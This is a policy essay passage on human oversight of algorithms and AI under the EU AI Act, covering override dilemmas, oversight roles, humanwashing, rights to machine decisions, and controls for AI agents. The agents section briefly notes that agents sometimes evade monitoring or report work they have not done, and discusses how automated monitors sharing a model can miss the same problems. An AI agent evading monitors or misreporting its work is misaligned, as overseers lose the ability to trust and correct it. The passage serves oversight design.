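Many American states require doctors and pharmacists to consult an algorithm before they prescribe or dispense controlled drugs such as opioids. The company behind one widely discussed score, NarxCare, insists the score is not meant to replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution, even if the doctor believes the score is wrong. Crootof and colleagues call this a double bind. Researchers worry that the score wrongly marks some cancer patients as going from doctor to doctor to collect drugs, and those patients need a doctor willing to ignore it.

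Willingness to override a system is not always enough either, because the system's design can make overriding it dangerous. In 2017 the captain of the American destroyer USS John S. McCain did not trust its error-prone new navigation system and switched it to manual mode. He was using his judgment much as defenders of override would want, but he did not know that manual mode removed several safeguards and let sailors transfer steering control between stations without realising it. The ship collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to putting a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

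*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures of oversight are often outside the supervisor's control, and that the law should assign responsibility accordingly instead of looking for scapegoats.

Reviewing many outputs can also make people less willing to check them. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI dismissed several contractors who were hired to grade its models' answers and had used AI to do it. These were a few people among hundreds, so the case doesn't show how common this is, but a tired benefits handler could easily ask a chatbot whether a fraud score looks right.

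Still, employers can do a lot about this by reducing caseloads, protecting people who override in good faith and letting staff practise using the controls. The third premise therefore fails mainly where an organisation will not take these steps, which is a reason to enforce Article 26 strictly rather than to stop relying on supervisors.

#### Designing for supervisors who fail

The legal scholar Johann Laux proposed in 2023 that institutions assume some people overseeing AI will lack competence or have bad incentives, and plan for it. He borrows the idea from democratic theory. A court uses twelve jurors instead of one partly because any one juror might be corrupt, and this built-in distrust gives the public a reason to trust the verdict.

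Laux derives six principles for overseeing AI: justification, limited terms of office, collective decisions, limited powers for each institution, accountability through complaints and courts, and transparency. The benefits office could have a separate team re-examine a sample of handlers' decisions, change its outside auditors every few years and publish what they find.

These principles can conflict. Rotating auditors makes them less dependent on one client but gives them less experience with its systems. Groups can amplify their members' mistakes as well as correct them. If the two-person rule for face matches is meant to improve judgment, Laux suggests adding a third person, because two people can hardly pool their opinions.

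The second layer of oversight also consists of people, with the same weaknesses as the first, but their job is easier. A handler has to decide about one claimant today, while a checking team can compare hundreds of finished cases, some with known outcomes, and notice that one handler never overrides the system.

### What the person is for

Whether human override is better than other safeguards depends on what legislators want from it. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles for a human in the loop and complain that policymakers rarely say which they have in mind. Only some of these roles require a power over the result:

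| Role | What the person contributes | Power the role needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes mistakes, unusual cases and bias | To change outputs |
| Resilience | Takes over when the system breaks down | To stop it and work without it |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the decision | None, but must know the real reasons |
| Dignitary | Treats the affected person with respect | Disputed |
| Accountability | Answers for the result | Enough control to make blame fair |
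| Stand-in | Shows that somebody has done something about the risk | None |
| Friction | Slows the system down | To delay a decision |
| Warm body | Keeps a human job | None |
| Interface | Helps people deal with the system | None |

One person often fills several roles and may do only one of them well. A handler might listen kindly to every claimant but never correct a mistake. That handler would not fulfil the purpose of Article 14, which is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and mostly calls for correction and resilience.

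Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the AI Act for making nobody responsible for the person and the machine as a single system. The staffing duties in Article 26 have since filled part of this gap. They also objected that nobody knows how to verify that a supervisor is protecting fundamental rights, and this objection still applies. Verification is harder here than in railway safety, where a regulator can count crashes, because people disagree about what a fair hiring decision is.

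### Whether oversight excuses bad tools

Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green doubts that people can provide this oversight, and argues that the policies make matters worse by reassuring the public about flawed tools and shifting the blame from the leaders who bought them to junior staff.

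In Detroit, police arrested an innocent Black man after a false face recognition match. The police chief and the companies that produced the system blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they chose to use such an unreliable tool. His argument partly resembles the moral crumple zone, but he objects to more than unfair blame. He would reject police face recognition even with perfect supervisors, because it would still expand surveillance, and in his view their oversight would only make it harder to argue for a ban.

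Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, to mean presenting a system as safe because it has a human in the loop. They suggest asking what effect the person has and what evidence there is for that effect. A provider of benefits software should be able to answer both questions before the sale.

The objection is convincing where oversight is the main reason for allowing a tool. In *Loomis*, a Wisconsin sentencing case, the court relied on judges' discretion to make up for doubts about a risk score. Green points out that the court praised the score for improving decisions, yet upheld the sentence because it would have been the same without the score. There is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence.

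But any safeguard can make a bad tool look respectable, including the public approval process that Green prefers. The AI Act also requires risk management, suitable data, accuracy and logs, so a provider cannot lawfully substitute human oversight for a sound system. The danger is that regulators will find an override button easier to check than the other requirements.

### Dignity and individual justice

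Some defenders of human judgment appeal to dignity rather than accuracy. The strong version of their argument holds that leaving an important decision about someone to a machine treats them as an object, and that human involvement is itself a form of respect. The weaker version holds that human involvement matters because of what the human does, such as listening to the claimant or considering unusual circumstances. The weaker version is more persuasive, because a handler who confirms a software-generated suspension in four seconds shows the claimant no more respect than a fully automated decision would. Pretending that someone considered the case may even be worse than admitting that nobody did.

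Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends human judgment on the ground of individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. An algorithm that learns from past cases cannot do this, because it works by generalising. The usual objection is that individual treatment can become favouritism. That risk is real, though the duty to treat like cases alike limits it.

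*Proceduralizing control and discretion* adds that a human decision-maker's discretion brings proportionality and common sense to the law, helps prevent gross miscarriages of justice and makes people feel heard. For example, a claimant whose benefit is stopped because a form was one day late would want the decision made by someone who can see that the penalty is absurd.

Another argument, from democratic equality, is that people who judge others should be able to end up in the same position themselves. A benefits handler may one day need sickness benefit, but software never will. This argument doesn't weaken as AI becomes more accurate, and it may be the best reason to keep people involved if software eventually outperforms them at everything else. However, it supports having a person actually make the decision, and gives little reason to have someone just glance at a list of outputs.

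Solove and Matsumi (2024) believe that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms cannot yet handle and may never be able to, but also that people often review algorithmic output badly. If both are true, it would be better for a handler to decide whether a suspension is fair and for software to find missing documents than for software to decide and the handler to check.

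Human involvement can also make a decision seem more legitimate than it is. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more. They warn that a person may be there to offer reasons unrelated to how the system reached its result.

### A right to a good machine decision

Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and harmful effects on society. Huq concludes that none of them justifies a general right, and that people should instead have an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that also respects due process, privacy and equality. This right is broader than calibration in the statistical sense, which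 for a fraud score means that about 70% of the claims rated at 70% risk are fraudulent.

Huq gives an example of how insisting on human judgment can lead to worse results. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, was replacing defective water pipes and had a very effective program for finding them. Residents had good reason to distrust their officials after the city's water crisis, and the city stopped using the program under community pressure. The people who then chose where to dig found far fewer defective pipes, so more of them stayed in the ground.

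Huq still leaves some decisions to people. Huq's article, which deals mainly with government decisions in the United States, concludes that machines should not decide where there is nothing suitable to predict or where the decision requires a moral judgment. Whether to stop a sick person's money over a small undeclared gift is a moral judgment. Huq and Binns would probably agree that a person should make that decision, but disagree about how many other decisions are like it.

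The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up Huq's proposal as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them, and suggests that the public may eventually demand decisions by AI. That would greatly weaken arguments based on what people currently find legitimate, but not those based on equality and individual justice.

### The cost in speed and scale

Organisations usually buy AI to handle more cases with fewer people, and human oversight reduces that gain. If benefits software flags 1,000 claims a day and each takes 12 minutes to review properly, the office needs 200 hours of review a day, or 25 handlers each working eight hours without a break. At two minutes a claim, four or five handlers could get through them all, but they would have little time to read each file.

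McClune argues that some companies now pay twice for the same expertise, because they dismissed senior staff to fund AI and then hired them back as contractors, often at higher rates, to supervise it. McClune gives no figures for how common this is. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues more broadly that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that this year's postponement only delayed the problem. Some legal scholars even want the law to require automation where AI outperforms people and delay is dangerous.

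During negotiations on the AI Act, the European Parliament proposed that people should not interfere with a system if this would increase risks or harm its performance. The final Article 14 omits this exception. That was probably wise, because a supervisor can rarely know in the moment whether an intervention will help, and a provider could have used the exception to discourage any intervention.

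Human review can also help by slowing decisions down. Michigan eventually reversed about 44,000 fraud cases and refunded $21 million. If a person had needed to approve each accusation, the agency would have made them more slowly, and somebody might have noticed the pattern after a few hundred. Agencies should therefore weigh the time and money that supervision takes against the harm from fast mistakes, including the harm to claimants. They have little reason to have a person check every small decision that is easy to undo, such as the order in which an office answers routine letters.

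### AI agents

AI agents make it much harder to combine supervision with speed. An agent plans a task and carries it out through other programs. Suppose a company's hiring agent handles 400 applications for one job. It reads each CV, scores it and writes to the applicant, for a total of 1,200 actions. A recruiter who spent 30 seconds approving each action would need ten hours, so the company might gain little from using the agent.

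Article 14 does not require this. Nannini and colleagues explain that, outside biometric identification, the words "appropriate and proportionate" tie the form of oversight to the risk that remains after other precautions. People may review an agent's actions afterwards, intervene while it works or monitor it continuously. The Commission's AI Office had issued no specific guidance on agents by early 2026, so how these options apply to them is still partly open to interpretation.

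#### Approval for serious actions

The company could require approval only for serious actions. Nannini and colleagues' examples of irreversible actions include emailing outsiders, making payments, changing live databases and releasing code. They argue that reviewing such an action afterwards is not enough if a mistake would leave an unacceptable risk. Under this approach, the recruiter would have to approve rejections, but the system could read CVs without approval. The same kind of action may also need closer attention in some cases than in others, for instance when a credit score is near the cut-off.

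To avoid a bottleneck, the agent can keep working on anything that does not depend on the action awaiting approval. For example, while one candidate's rejection awaits approval, the agent can still arrange interviews with other candidates.

This arrangement can satisfy Article 14 if the provider has chosen the serious actions well. Its main weakness is that a mistake early in the chain may look harmless until the end. If the agent misread a degree certificate at the start, the recruiter may see only a tidy summary saying the candidate is unqualified. The approval screen should therefore show the CV beside the summary and let the recruiter have the agent redo the earlier step.

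#### Sampling

The recruiter could instead check a random sample. If the agent has wrongly handled 20 of the 400 applications and the recruiter checks 20 at random, the recruiter has about a 65% chance of finding at least one mistake. On average, the recruiter would find one and miss 19. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that an agent has a fault, but it helps few of the applicants whose applications were wrongly handled.

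Sampling alone would probably not satisfy Article 14 for decisions that are hard to reverse, because supervisors must be able to override an output "in any particular situation". The recruiter would at least need to be able to open and correct applications outside the sample and to stop the agent when the sample shows problems. Rejections that nobody examined could also count as solely automated decisions under the GDPR.

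#### Automated monitors

A second program could monitor every action and alert the recruiter to suspicious ones. It is not subject to boredom, and it can block a payment in milliseconds. But Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons, so a monitor cannot replace the recruiter, though it can help them decide where to look. The recruiter would then depend on the monitor to detect problems, and if both programs use the same underlying model, they may miss the same ones. Checking a random sample of the actions that the monitor did not flag would help find problems it missed.

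AI agents sometimes evade monitoring or report work they have not done, so controls and logs need to be outside the model. Nannini and colleagues recommend technical limits over instructions. For example, an agent that summarises emails should have permission only to read them, because telling it not to delete anything does not prevent deletion. Such limits leave fewer dangerous actions for a supervisor to catch, though they aren't a form of override.

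#### Agents that change

Some agents build up a memory over time or find new ways to combine their tools, so their behaviour gradually changes. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot meet the AI Act's requirements if its provider cannot trace these changes. They wrote in April 2026, before the EU postponed the high-risk duties, so this will not keep Annex III agents off the market before December 2027. Their conclusion is still convincing, because a supervisor has to understand a system's limits, and nobody can explain those limits if the provider does not know how the agent has changed.

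They advise providers to save regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and rules, and to compare its current behaviour with the behaviour they originally tested. Supervisors should also hear about any changes in the agent, since a recruiter who learned in March which CVs it misreads may be looking for the wrong mistakes by June.

### Testing, audits, bans and appeals

Other safeguards can prevent many more errors than a single supervisor can. Green wants government agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before they use it. They would first ask whether the use is unacceptable in principle, and then how much discretion the decision needs and how far they can trust the algorithm:

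| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

At a benefits office, a reliable program could check whether a medical certificate has expired, while a caseworker would decide whether hardship excuses a late one.

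If the plan combines people with an algorithm, the agency would have to show that the combination works, ideally by testing it first with ordinary volunteers and then with the staff who will use it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar process since 2018, which requires city departments to publish a report and get the council's permission before they use surveillance technology.

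This would have stopped a program as bad as MIDAS, and it makes the people who buy a system answer for it. But a council may approve an unjust tool because voters like it. Laux supports testing but warns that a written justification can create an illusion of certainty about fundamental rights, where people disagree about what a good result is. Testing also cannot find the unforeseen errors described in the first premise.

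Audits can reveal patterns that no individual handler would notice, such as more false accusations in one district than in another. But they usually come after the harm, as in Michigan. An auditor who hopes to work for the same company next year has a reason to be lenient, so Laux suggests rotating auditors.

A ban is the right remedy when a tool would be harmful even if it made no mistakes. If people object to police face recognition because it lets the state track everyone, having an officer correct false matches does not address their objection. But bans also rule out good uses. A benefits office that could use no software at all would make claimants wait longer.

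Stronger rights of appeal give affected persons some control, but in Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq warns that appeals could increase the number of errors. Suppose most of the people who challenge an exam-marking system are wealthy parents of children who deserved their low grades. If human reviewers give in to some of them, the final results will be less accurate than the system's. Huq would rather have reviewers examine the system's overall performance and improve it.

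Appeals can provide evidence about faults in the system, but the office should still allow them as a way to correct individual decisions. A sick claimant who has wrongly lost an income needs it restored this week and cannot wait until next year for better software. Appeals tend to favour confident, well-off people, but the office could reduce this bias by helping claimants appeal and by checking similar cases whenever an appeal succeeds.
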